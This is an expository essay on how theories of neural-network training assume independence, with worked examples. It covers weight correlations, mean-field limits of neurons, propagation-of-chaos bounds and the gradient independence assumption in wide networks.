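# Independence assumptions in theories of how neural networks learn, and where they fail

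## What does it mean to assume independence in a theory of learning?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

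Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores the network's errors on example data, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. During training, the network learns to represent features, which are properties of the input it can use, such as "contains the word December".

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers know the training rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient. They argue that the difficulty comes from the equations being nonlinear, coupled and enormous in number. They want a theory of training modelled on the branches of mechanics in physics. It should make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check, cover the training process and the final weights in a single account, and be useful to engineers. They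 accept interim assumptions about weights and dynamics as tools, provided that someone eventually explains them from first principles. They also want the theory to be explicit about where it breaks down.

In many of the interim assumptions now in use, theorists treat two quantities as independent even though they might be related.

### Correlation, independence and the Gaussian

Two quantities X and Y are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. The average of their product is then the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E means "average". The same holds for any function of X times any function of Y.

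Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. The covariance of X and Y is the average product of their deviations from their means, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, a number between -1 and 1. Independent quantities have zero correlation, but quantities with zero correlation can still be dependent. For example, if X is -1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and Y is X squared, their correlation is zero even though X determines Y.

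Jointly Gaussian variables, which have bell-shaped distributions, are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. The formula for their joint distribution contains only their means and covariances, so these determine every other statistic. For example, if X and Y are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation c, then the average of X²Y² is 1 + 2c². When c = 0, this is 1, the product of the averages of X² and Y², as independence requires. Statisticians express the same point with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and the covariance. For a Gaussian distribution, all the later cumulants are zero.

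Assuming independence greatly reduces the number of quantities needed to describe a set of variables. Without it, a thousand Gaussian variables need a thousand means and about half a million variances and covariances, and a thousand yes-or-no variables with arbitrary dependence need a probability for each of 2^1000 combinations.

### Why the equations do not close

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, use about the smallest network that shows the problem. It has two weights in a row, a and w, its output is their product aw, and the desired output is 2. Gradient descent in very small steps gives

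da/dt = (2 - aw)w  and  dw/dt = (2 - aw)a.

If the starting weights are random, averaging the equation for w over many runs gives dE[w]/dt = 2E[a] - E[a²w], which contains the average of a product of three factors. The equation for that average contains averages of products of five factors, such as a²w³, and the equations for those contain products of seven. Every equation is exact, but however many we write down, they always include an average that has no equation yet, which is called the closure problem.

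The simplest way out is to factor the averages. Replacing E[a²w] with E[a]²E[w], and doing the same in the equation for a, leaves two equations in two unknowns. If a and w start as independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, both averages start at zero and stay there under the factored equations, so the predicted average output is E[a]E[w] = 0. But practically every run actually ends with aw = 2, some with both weights positive and the rest with both negative. The factored theory therefore gets the average of each weight right but misses everything the network learned, which is a correlation between its weights.

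This problem can arise even without randomness. Wang and colleagues compare the starting points (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) for a network with two weights, a and w. The output is 1 at both points, but it rises at a rate of 2 from the first and 4.25 from the second, so the output alone does not determine how it will change. The output and a² + w² together do determine how both will change, but tracking these two quantities is no simpler than tracking the two weights.

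The least mean squares (LMS) filter is a single linear neuron that signal-processing engineers use to imitate an unknown system. The standard analysis assumes that the current weights are independent of the current input, so one equation per weight is enough to describe the average weights. This assumption is strictly false, because the signal moves through the filter one sample at a time and consecutive inputs share most of their entries. *Exact Expectation Analysis of the Deficient-Length LMS Algorithm* (Lara, Tarrataca and Haddad, 2018) drops the assumption and uses a program to generate every equation that the exact treatment requires. The number of equations is finite because the signal it analyzes has a finite memory, but a filter with twelve weights still requires more than eight million.

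How much an exact analysis improves on one that assumes independence depends on the step size. For a filter with three weights and a step of 0.004, both predictions matched simulation. A step that small barely changes the weights in response to any one input, so the weights depend little on recent inputs. At a step of 0.08, only the exact prediction matched the simulation. The worst discrepancy was in the largest step that keeps the filter stable, which was 0.186 under the independence assumption and 0.085 in the exact analysis.

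For deep networks, the list of equations never ends. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, start from the neural tangent kernel, a function of two examples that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. The kernel determines how the outputs change during training, but its own rate of change depends on a kernel of three examples, which depends on a kernel of four, and so on. Huang and Yau observe that this hierarchy must be truncated before it can be used to make predictions. Bahri and Hanin (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, liken it to the chain of equations that physicists write for interacting particles. Models of biological neurons have the same problem. In *Systematic fluctuation expansion for neural network activity equations* (2009), the simplest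 remedy is again to assume that all higher averages factor into products of mean activities. The resulting equations are finite and solvable, but they contain no information about fluctuations, as *p-Adic statistical field theory of fluctuation effects in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) notes of the same assumption.

Averages can sometimes form a closed system without assuming independence. Wang and colleagues also trained a network of 240 ReLU neurons, with 720 parameters, on three inputs. As long as no neuron switched on or off on any of those inputs, 15 averages formed a closed system and reproduced the outputs to about one part in ten trillion. This required no independence assumption because the 15 quantities are averages of products, such as output weight times input weight across a group of neurons, and so already include the correlations that matter. The result covers only a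 short stretch of training and the three training inputs. A smooth reduced description that recovered the network's whole input-output function exactly would need at least two thirds as many variables as the network has parameters.

### The presumption of independence

Factoring an expectation is a guess, but it need not be arbitrary. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe the reasoning behind it in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Someone who has estimates for X and Y but knows nothing about how they are related should estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y], then revise that estimate if they notice a reason for X and Y to be correlated.

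Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, and hence about N/(ln N)² pairs. Together, the known corrections raise this estimate by only about 30 percent. The largest doubles it, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime, but the other corrections partly cancel this increase.

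Run the same argument on x and x + 1 and it again predicts infinitely many pairs, with probability 1. There is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Nothing inside the calculation warned of this. As Christiano and colleagues stress, the probabilities that come out of such an argument cover bad luck and leave out the chance that somebody overlooked a connection. (They were after a formal "heuristic estimator" that would handle such revisions, and knew of none that met all their conditions.)

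We should expect independence assumptions about neural networks to overlook some dependencies, because gradient descent changes all the weights in response to the same errors. Even weights that start out independent have a common cause acting on them from the first step.

### A worked example with two inputs

The damage is already visible in a model with no hidden layer at all. Take two inputs, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The quantity to predict equals one of the inputs, and the other is irrelevant, so the target weights w* are (1, 0). Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error, in very small steps, follows

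dw/dt = -S(w - w*),

where S is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Call the weight on the relevant input p and the weight on the irrelevant input q. Written out, the equations are

dp/dt = (1 - p) - 0.9q  and  dq/dt = 0.9(1 - p) - q.

Assuming independent inputs means replacing the correlation of 0.9 with 0. Then q never changes, and p rises to 1 as 1 - e^(-t). If the correlation is kept, q initially grows almost as fast as p, because the irrelevant input is a good substitute for the relevant one while p is small.

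| Time | Weights, assuming independence | Actual weights | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.39, 0) | (0.33, 0.28) | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.86, 0) | (0.58, 0.40) | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10 | (1.00, 0) | (0.82, 0.18) | under 0.00001 | 0.0068 |
| 30 | (1.00, 0) | (0.98, 0.02) | under 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

At time 2, an input with no bearing on the answer has a weight of 0.40, more than two thirds of the weight on the input that matters. Adding the two equations shows that p + q approaches 1 at rate 1.9, and subtracting them shows that p - q approaches 1 at rate 0.1. The total weight therefore settles quickly, but its division between the two inputs takes nineteen times as long to settle. The weight on the irrelevant input peaks near time 1.6 and then halves about every seven units of time. Both theories give the same final weights, (1, 0), but training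 always stops at a finite time, before the weights reach those values.

In the error columns, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.034 by time 2, while the independence theory predicts 0.018. The two values are hard to tell apart on a plot that starts at 1, so a researcher who tested the theory on the loss alone might well have accepted it.

*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) finds the same sequence in a two-layer linear network whose inputs vary mostly along one direction. The weights first grow in the direction of the correlation between input and output, which is (1, 0.9) in the two-input model, and then turn sharply towards the true target.

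Although the two inputs in the example are correlated, their sum and difference, each divided by the square root of 2, are uncorrelated, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. A theory written in terms of the sum and difference is exact. In *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, Valeyre (2026) uses this kind of rotation to treat Gaussian inputs with any covariance as if they were independent. However, the rotation does not make the variances equal, and describing learning in terms of the original inputs still requires rotating back, which mixes the fast rate and the slow one in every weight.

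### Where theorists assume independence

Seven versions of the assumption recur in theories of learning.

- Neurons are independent of one another: in the mean-field limit of infinite width, each neuron responds only to the average effect of all the others.
- Weights are independent of the signals they carry, so a theorist can average a weight separately from the activation or gradient that it multiplies.
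- Features are Gaussian, which means that random variables with the same means and covariances can stand in for the real outputs of a layer.
- Training samples are fresh, so the current weights hold no trace of the example they are about to meet.
- Inputs are uncorrelated, as in the wrong version of the two-input model.
- Skills are separate, and a network acquires each one on a schedule that does not depend on the others.
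- Stored features are separate as well: they turn up independently in the data, so when a layer packs them into overlapping directions, their effects on one another behave like random noise.

Some of these assumptions have been proved to hold in a limit. Bahri and Hanin show that in a randomly initialised network of infinite width, the average of a squared weight times a signal term factors, and that the higher members of the kernel hierarchy shrink as width grows. Huang and Yau proved that cutting off the hierarchy gives accurate answers for wide networks with smooth activation functions, over a training time that lengthens with width. Such results come with error bounds, so one can at least ask whether a given network is wide enough. But in the infinite-width limit where the kernel stays constant, the hidden features never change, so the limit leaves out the feature learning that many theorists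 wanted to explain. Simon and colleagues describe a different scaling of the weights under which features do change at infinite width, though the equations are harder to solve.

Whether fresh sampling holds depends on how the model is trained. In Valeyre's linear neuron, each example appears once, so the weights are independent of the next input, and the mean squared errors of the N weights obey N closed equations with no approximation. That argument no longer applies if the data are reused.

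Assuming that inputs are uncorrelated is a modelling choice. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2013) explicitly made this assumption to simplify the analysis, noting that it holds exactly for whitened data, which has been preprocessed to remove correlations. According to Watanabe and colleagues, many later exact solutions for linear networks rely on the same assumption, and exact formulas are generally unavailable without it. Widening a network does not make a dataset's inputs uncorrelated, nor does it make skills separate or features occur separately. These are claims about the world that produced the data, and only measurement can show whether they are true.

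Mathematicians have proved that replacing features with Gaussian ones is harmless for some models, but in other cases the approximation may stop holding as training continues. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding down the stairs*, trained two-layer networks on data with correlated hidden variables behind the inputs, then evaluated them on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The losses on the two kinds of input agreed for about 10,000 steps, so a check at step 5,000 would not have revealed a problem. After that, the networks were using structure in the data that a covariance matrix does not capture.

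## Can neurons be treated as independent of one another during training?

In a network with one wide hidden layer, neurons can mostly be treated as independent of one another during training. They do interact, but each one responds to the average of all the others, and no single neuron has much effect on an average of thousands. The width required depends on how long training lasts, and until recently the proofs covered only very short training. With four or more layers, the same argument leads to a limit in which most of the network learns almost nothing.

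### The mean-field limit

Take a layer of m neurons and let the network's output be their average,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ s(w_i·x),

where w_i is the list of input weights of neuron i, and s is the nonlinear function that every neuron applies to its weighted sum. The desired output is y. Each neuron supplies only 1/m of the output, so its gradient is also of order 1/m, and theorists speed up training by a factor of m to compensate. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error, in very small steps, then gives

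dw_i/dt = E[(y - f(x)) s'(w_i·x) x],

where s' is the slope of s and E averages over the data. The other neurons appear in this equation only through f(x). Writing f(x) out as a sum splits the velocity into two parts,

dw_i/dt = ∇F(w_i) - (1/m) Σ_j ∇K(w_i, w_j),

with F(w) = E[y s(w·x)] and K(w, w') = E[s(w·x) s(w'·x)]. The gradients are with respect to neuron i's own weights. The first part moves the neuron towards weights whose output correlates with the target, and the second moves it away from weights whose output the other neurons already supply.

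As m goes to infinity, the average over neurons becomes an average over a distribution ρ, which records how the neurons' weights are spread out. Every neuron then has a velocity v(w, ρ) that depends on its own weights and on the distribution, but not on any other neuron in particular. Neurons that start as independent random draws and then all follow this one fixed rule remain independent draws. This is the mean-field limit. The distribution itself obeys the continuity equation,

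∂ρ/∂t = -∇·(ρ v(w, ρ)),

which also describes a fluid: the density at a point changes only because neurons flow in or out.

The distribution determines the output, the output determines the velocities, and the velocities change the distribution, so any solution has to be self-consistent. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan (2026), in *Mean field sequence*, compare this to supply and demand. Each buyer decides how much to buy at the going price, which no single buyer can move, but everyone's decisions together set that price.

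Several groups worked out this limit around 2018, according to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The limit requires the factor of 1/m. With 1/√m instead, the weights barely move, which leads to the limit with a constant neural tangent kernel.

The mean-field limit treats neurons as independent of one another but keeps every correlation inside a neuron. This is enough to reach the target in a wider version of the two-weight network that Wang and colleagues analysed. With m copies of that network side by side, the output f is the average of a_i w_i, and the target is still 2. Each copy follows da/dt = (2 - f)w and dw/dt = (2 - f)a, so a + w grows and a - w shrinks by the same factor for every neuron. If all the weights start as independent draws from a standard bell curve, the infinite-width equations have an exact solution. The averages of a and w both stay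 at zero, while the output rises to 2 and the correlation between a and w within a neuron rises from 0 to 0.89. Treating a and w as independent of each other gave an output of 0.

The same example shows how independence fails at small width. Training ends with the average of the products a_i w_i at exactly 2, so if one neuron's product is larger, the others must be smaller on average. Across random starts, this forces a correlation of exactly -1/(m - 1) between any two products. The correlation is -1 with two neurons and only -0.0001 with 10,000, but 10,000 neurons form 50 million pairs, so the effect on the output is still large enough to matter. If the products were drawn independently from the mean-field distribution, the output would be 2 give or take 3/√m, or 0.3 for a hundred neurons. The trained network's output is exactly 2 because the small correlations together cancel all of the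 sampling noise. A theory that treats neurons as independent can therefore describe every pair accurately but mispredict how much the output varies between runs.

### Propagation of chaos

At finite width, moving one neuron changes f slightly, which changes the velocity of every other neuron, and these changes might build up. Propagation of chaos is the property that neurons that start independent stay nearly independent as they train together. "Chaos" here means independence, and the term comes from Mark Kac's work on the kinetic theory of gases. Formally, for any two well-behaved functions g and h, the average of g(w_1)h(w_2) over two neurons approaches the product of the separate averages as m grows.

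The usual proof pairs each real neuron with an ideal copy that starts with the same weights. During training, the real neuron's weights change according to the output of the actual network, and the copy's according to the output of the infinite one. The copies don't affect one another, so they are exactly independent. If every real neuron stays close to its copy, the real neurons are nearly independent too. *A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks* (Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura, 2019) outlines this proof before turning to deeper networks.

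Two effects drive a neuron and its copy apart. An average over m random draws misses the true average by about 1/√m, so the velocities differ slightly from the start. Then, once the weights differ, the velocities differ further. If a gap of a given size changes the velocities by at most L times that size, the gap Δ satisfies

dΔ/dt ≤ LΔ + 1/√m,  and so  Δ ≤ (e^(Lt) - 1)/(L√m).

Mathematicians call this a Grönwall bound, and its exponential growth makes it nearly useless for long training. If L = 1, a fluctuation of size 1/√m that grows as e^t reaches order one at t = (ln m)/2, which is 4.6 for 10,000 neurons and 6.9 for a million. Keeping the fluctuation below order one for each additional unit of time requires e², or about 7.4, times as many neurons.

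Sometimes neurons do separate from their ideal copies this fast. Suppose a neuron starts exactly balanced between two opposite directions, in a network whose starting distribution is symmetric, and any imbalance grows exponentially at rate 1. By symmetry, the ideal copy never moves. The real neuron is subject to a sampling imbalance of about 1/√m, so it is far from its copy by about t = (ln m)/2. The infinite-width theory then predicts that the neuron never learns anything, but in a network of 10,000 neurons it starts learning after about 4.6 units of time.

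### Longer training

Many targets take far longer than that to learn. A single-index target depends on the input through one hidden direction u. A neuron with a random direction in d dimensions starts with an alignment α = w·u of about 1/√d, and at first the alignment grows roughly as

dα/dt = α^(k-1),

where k is the information exponent, the lowest order at which the target correlates with its hidden direction. For k = 4, the alignment takes about d/2 units of time to reach order one. With 1,024 inputs that is 512 units, and the bound above (with L = 1) would require about 10^445 neurons.

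Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, avoid this by using the fact that a neuron that moves slowly also amplifies errors slowly. In the equation above, a small gap δ in the alignment grows as dδ/dt = (k-1)α^(k-2)δ. Dividing by the equation for α shows that δ grows in proportion to α^(k-1). The gap therefore grows by a factor of d^((k-1)/2) as the alignment rises from 1/√d to about 1, however long the rise takes. For k = 4 and 32 inputs, that factor is 181. A Grönwall bound, which applies the fastest rate of 3 to all 15.5 units of time, gives about 10^20.

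The interaction between neurons complicates this. One neuron could amplify an error and, through f, transfer it to a second neuron that has not yet started to move quickly, which would amplify it again. A long enough chain of these transfers would bring back exponential growth even though no neuron amplified anything by much. Glasgow and colleagues exclude it with a stability condition. Over a training time T, an error in one neuron may disturb the others by at most about 1/T on average, leaving out those that have already neared their destination, and no neuron may amplify an error more than polynomially. (A quantity is polynomial in d if some fixed power of d bounds it.)

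They also require local convexity. The target must be a network with a finite number of "teacher" neurons, and any neuron close to a teacher must be pulled towards it, though the pull may weaken as the network's error falls. Gaps between neurons and their copies then tend to close near a teacher. Under these conditions, and a symmetry requirement on the teachers, the average gap is at most a polynomial in d and t divided by the square root of m or of the number of training samples, whichever is smaller, so polynomial width is enough for polynomial training time.

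For single-index targets, the theorem requires at least d^(13k) neurons, which is about 10^78 for k = 4 and d = 32 inputs. But in simulations with 32 inputs, the squared difference between the outputs of narrower and wider networks was already falling in proportion to 1/m at 4,096 neurons. Glasgow and colleagues ran these simulations to look for a target for which propagation of chaos fails, and found none, even among targets that violate their assumptions. I would give these results more weight than the exponent in the theorem, but the simulations did not compare many input dimensions, so how the required width grows with d is still a conjecture.

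The proof does not cover targets spread over a continuum of teachers, or targets whose shape differs from the neurons' nonlinearity. It also excludes an information exponent of 2, because nearly all the neurons then speed up at the same time and the stability condition fails. Glasgow and colleagues say they do not know whether the 1/T part of that condition is necessary.

The theorem also keeps every weight vector at length 1, and without that restriction the independence can fail outright. If neurons can grow without limit, the infinite network can learn by enlarging the small fraction of neurons that happened to start unusually well aligned, instead of by turning typical ones. For k = 4 this reduces the training time from order d to order √d. With 1,024 inputs, these neurons have a starting alignment above 0.18, compared with a typical 0.03, and fewer than one neuron in 50 million starts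 that well aligned. A network of ordinary width contains none of them, so its training cannot match the infinite network's.

### A bound that holds for all time

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, drop the assumptions about teachers and convexity. They use the fact that the force on a neuron is proportional to the network's remaining error, so the rate at which that force amplifies gaps is at most a constant times √L(t), where L(t) is now how far the infinite network's loss is above its lowest possible value. The total amplification over all of training is at most the exponential of a constant times the integral of √L(t), so it is finite if that integral is finite.

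If the loss falls as t^(-c), the integral is finite when c is greater than 2. The squared difference between the two networks' outputs then stays below a bound that shrinks as m^(-c/6), or as 1/m once c reaches 6. At c = 3, a hundred times as many neurons reduce the bound tenfold. The last step of the proof uses the fact that gradient descent never raises the loss, so once both networks have trained long enough to be close to the target, they stay close to it and therefore to each other.

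This bound covers only the output. In the two-weight example with 10,000 neurons, the output converges to exactly 2, but each neuron's a + w typically settles 0.7 percent away from that of its ideal copy. The drift can be much larger in directions that barely affect the output. In a simple model from Glasgow and Bruna, the restoring force along some direction is 0.0001 times the displacement, so a steady push of 0.0001 eventually moves the weights by 1 while changing the output by only 0.01. Such drift matters for working out what individual neurons have learned, but not for predicting test error.

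The exponential also remains. It now depends on the integral, which keeps growing during a long wait before the loss starts to fall. A wait of order ln d is manageable because e^(ln d) = d, but a wait of order d, as for k = 4, is too long. The 2025 theorem therefore covers long waits for a restricted class of targets, the 2026 theorem covers long final approaches for a much wider class, and neither covers a general target with both.

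It is also unproved that c must be greater than 2. Glasgow and Bruna tested the condition on networks of 32,768 neurons, using four targets of different smoothness. With 128 inputs the integral levelled off for all four, but with two inputs it kept growing for the least smooth target. These networks used ReLU neurons, which the theorem's smoothness assumptions exclude. Glasgow and Bruna acknowledge that improvement is slower than t^(-2) on many practical tasks, so the theorem does not apply to a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

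### Training neurons one at a time

Vaintrob and Greenspan carried out a more direct experiment, based on self-consistency, in April 2026. They trained a wide network with two inputs in the usual way, with all its neurons interacting. Each neuron has two input weights, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane, and the trained neurons formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. They then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each from its own random start and without interacting with the other new neurons. The new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network made by combining them had nearly the same loss as the original.

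When Vaintrob and Greenspan used a background from a different theory, in which the neurons' weights stay closer to a Gaussian cloud, the new neurons did not line up with it, so the earlier result was not guaranteed. The trained cloud was therefore a self-consistent solution, and a neuron needed only the combined output of the others to reach its place in it.

However, the experiment covers only the end of training, so it does not show that the neurons were independent earlier. The match between the clouds was also judged by eye. In the velocity equation, a background that fits the target perfectly makes y - f(x) zero and exerts no force on a new neuron, so the test can work only if noise, a penalty on large weights or unfinished training leaves some error.

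A theory of independent neurons may explain even some of the elaborate algorithms that researchers find inside networks. Vaintrob and Greenspan's best example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a third, as on a clock face. A network trained on this task can memorise its training examples first and only later, often abruptly, start getting new sums right, which researchers call grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues had analysed such a network and found that it used trigonometry, representing numbers as waves.

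Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel account for these waves in *Grokking as a First-order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. According to Vaintrob and Greenspan, the paper solves for the self-consistent distribution of neurons and derives the waves without assuming them. The predicted distribution agreed very closely with experiments at large but realistic widths. The theory also predicts what fraction of all possible sums the training set must contain before the network switches from memorising to generalising. Each neuron is still drawn independently from the distribution, whose shape contains all the structure.

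Rubin and colleagues assumed Bayesian learning, in which the data define a probability distribution over weights and the trained network is a sample from it. This theory does not model training over time, so it can predict how much data a network needs to generalise, but not how many steps the network will spend memorising first, which is the part of grokking that surprised people.

### Leaving out the interaction altogether

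Some analyses go further and drop the K term from the velocity. Each neuron then maximises its own correlation with the target, regardless of the others. This is a much stronger assumption than mean-field independence, in which neurons still respond to their combined output. In the two-weight example, dropping K removes the feedback that stops training at the target of 2, so the output passes 2 at t = 0.36 and reaches 27 by t = 1.

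Fixing the length of each weight vector prevents the runaway growth, but the neurons can still end up pointing in the wrong direction. Suppose the target is the sum of two teacher neurons with directions u_1 and u_2, the inputs are Gaussian, and s is the polynomial z⁴ - 6z² + 3. F(w) is then proportional to (w·u_1)⁴ + (w·u_2)⁴. If the angle between the teachers is less than 60 degrees, this function has a single peak, halfway between them (and its mirror image). Without the K term, every neuron goes to the midpoint and the network never learns the two separate directions. The K term counters this by pushing apart neurons that gather at the midpoint.

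Glasgow and colleagues point to this kind of failure for teachers separated by a small angle. They add that analyses ignoring interactions between neurons cannot show that a network will learn a target shaped differently from its neurons' nonlinearity, because fitting such a target requires different neurons to do different things.

### Deeper networks

Araújo and colleagues extended the mean-field limit to networks with three or more hidden layers, keeping the first and last sets of weights fixed at their random starting values. In their limit, some weights remain dependent on one another. A weight in the middle of the network connects to the input and the output through a huge number of paths, whose effects average out, so it becomes independent of every other weight. A weight in the second set connects back to the input through only one first-layer weight and stays dependent on it, and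 something similar happens at the output end. Araújo and colleagues therefore work with whole paths of weights, from input to output, instead of single weights or neurons.

The averaging that decouples the middle weights also makes the middle neurons alike. Each receives the average of m signals from the layer below, each multiplied by an independent random weight. With m = 10,000 and weights of mean 0 and variance 1, that average differs between neurons by only about a hundredth of the size of a typical signal. *Modeling from Features* (2020) observes that all the neurons in a middle layer then essentially behave as one. The gradient for a weight between two middle layers is the forward signal from the neuron below times the backward signal from the neuron above. If neither signal varies within its layer, every weight between the two layers gets the same update.

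Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied networks with at least four layers whose weights start as independent draws from the same distribution. They proved that, for common architectures, all the weights in a middle layer move by the same amount throughout training, so the layer has only one effective parameter, however many weights it contains.

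If the starting weights average zero, as they normally do in practice, not even that parameter moves. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) explains that the signals entering the middle layers shrink to zero as the width grows, and that in a deep enough network the gradients vanish too. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) shows that with more than four layers, the infinitely wide network starts at a stationary point and learns nothing. One of the paper's remedies is to use very large learning rates at the start of training.

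Nguyen and Pham's remedy is to replace independent starting weights with correlated ones that keep the neurons in every layer diverse. They proved that networks of any depth can then reach the lowest possible loss, provided that training converges in a suitable sense. With independent starting weights, they could prove this only for networks with two or three layers.

Real deep networks start with independent weights and still learn, because their middle layers do not use the 1/m scaling. With a factor of 1/√m, the random differences between neurons' inputs stay the same size however wide the layer becomes, so the neurons remain distinct. The mathematics is harder because the law of large numbers is no longer enough, and the theory has to track those differences through every layer.

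## Can weights be treated as independent of the signals they carry?

Theorists can treat a wide network's weights as independent of its signals at the start of training if the output weights are random with mean zero. They can no longer do so after the first gradient step, because that step moves each weight in a direction that depends on the signal that weight just carried.

### Signals in a random deep network

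Take a deep network with m neurons per layer and the scaling that real networks use, so that every weight starts as an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/m. Each neuron also adds a random constant, its bias, with variance σ_b². Let z be the sum that a neuron computes and s(z) its output. If q_l is the variance of z in layer l, then

q_l = σ_w² E[s(√q_(l-1) Z)²] + σ_b²,

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. This recursion treats the weights into layer l as independent of the signals from layer l - 1. At the start of training they are, because those signals depend only on the weights of earlier layers. The average of a squared weight times a squared signal therefore factors exactly. The only approximation is to treat z as Gaussian, which is accurate for large m because z is a sum of many small terms.

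To compute gradients, training sends an error signal backwards through the same weights. Let δ_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron i's sum. Then

δ_i = s'(z_i) Σ_j W_ji δ_j,

where j runs over the neurons in the next layer and W_ji is the weight from i to j. If W_ji were independent of everything else in this formula, the mean square of δ in layer l, written g_l, would obey

g_l = χ g_(l+1),  with  χ = σ_w² E[s'(√q Z)²],

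where q is the value at which the forward variance settles.

For ReLU neurons without biases, both recursions multiply their quantity by σ_w²/2 at every layer. With σ_w² = 2, signals and gradients keep their size at any depth. With σ_w² = 1.8, the mean squared gradient falls to 0.5 percent of its original value after 50 layers, and with σ_w² = 2.2 it grows 117-fold.

In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues used these recursions to predict which networks can learn. For a smooth, bounded s such as tanh, χ also controls the forward pass. When χ is below 1, any two inputs become more alike at each layer, and the difference between them fades over about -1/ln χ layers, or 9.5 layers when χ = 0.9. A much deeper network therefore produces nearly the same output for every input. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, networks trained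 successfully only when their depth was not much larger than the number of layers over which such differences survive.

### The gradient independence assumption

Unlike the forward recursion, the backward one needs an assumption about dependence, because the error signal δ_j contains the slope s'(z_j), and z_j is a sum that includes W_ji. Schoenholz and colleagues made the gradient independence assumption, which is that the backward pass uses a fresh set of weights, independent of those in the forward pass. Calculations based on it kept agreeing with simulations of wide networks, even though, as Yang (2020) remarks in *Tensor Programs II*, it seems absurd to assume that a matrix is independent of its own transpose.

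The assumption could fail because changing a weight W_ji shifts δ_j, the signal it multiplies, by an amount proportional to the change. The product W_ji δ_j can therefore contain a term proportional to W_ji². Since a single weight has a typical size of 1/√m, this term is of order 1/m. One such term is negligible, but the sum over j contains m of them. If they all have the same sign, their total is of order one, as large as the rest of the sum.

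Yang found a condition that prevents this, the Simple GIA Check (for "gradient independence assumption"). The output weights must have mean zero, be drawn independently of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. A weight matrix can interact with its own transpose only through the output weights. If those weights have random signs, so do the terms this interaction produces, and they cancel.

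Under this condition, Yang proved that the neural tangent kernel of a randomly initialised network converges to a fixed limit as width grows, and that the gradient independence assumption gives the correct limit. The proof covers practically every standard architecture, including recurrent networks, where reusing the same weight matrix at every time step might be expected to build up correlations. In simulations of a recurrent network, a transformer and a network with batch normalisation, at widths from 64 to 8,192, the gap between the kernel and its limit shrank roughly as one over the square root of the width.

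### A network that breaks the assumption

Yang also gives a small network that fails the check because its output is a plain average instead of a sum with random weights. Every neuron in its first hidden layer outputs 1. A random matrix W, whose entries have variance 1/m, multiplies this vector of ones. Each neuron in the second layer then squares its input, and the network outputs the average of the squares.

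The slope of z² is 2z, so the backward pass multiplies 2W applied to the list of ones by the transpose of W. After multiplying by m to undo the averaging, the gradient at neuron i of the first layer is

2 Σ_j W_ji² + 2 Σ_j Σ_(k≠i) W_ji W_jk.

The double sum contains products of different weights, which have random signs. For large m, twice this sum behaves like a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 4. The single sum contains m squares that average 1/m each, so it comes to 1 and contributes 2 to the gradient.

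If the backward pass used an independently drawn matrix, each square W_ji² would become a product of two unrelated weights, which averages to zero. The gradient independence assumption therefore predicts a mean gradient of 0 instead of the true 2, and a mean squared gradient of 4 instead of the true 8. Widening the network does not remove these errors, because the omitted term stays the same size.

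Random output weights fix this. If v_j is the output weight of neuron j, with mean 0 and variance 1, the single sum becomes 2 Σ_j v_j W_ji² after suitably rescaling the output. Its terms now have random signs, so with 10,000 neurons the sum is typically about 0.035 instead of 2.

### The Free Independence Principle

Random matrix theory offers another justification for the assumption. The backward pass alternates between multiplying by a transposed weight matrix Wᵀ and a diagonal matrix D that holds the slope s'(z) of each neuron. D depends on W because the slopes depend on the weights. But Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs III*, proved that in a randomly initialised network of any standard architecture, W and D become "free" of each other, the random-matrix analogue of independence, as the width grows. He calls this the Free Independence Principle.

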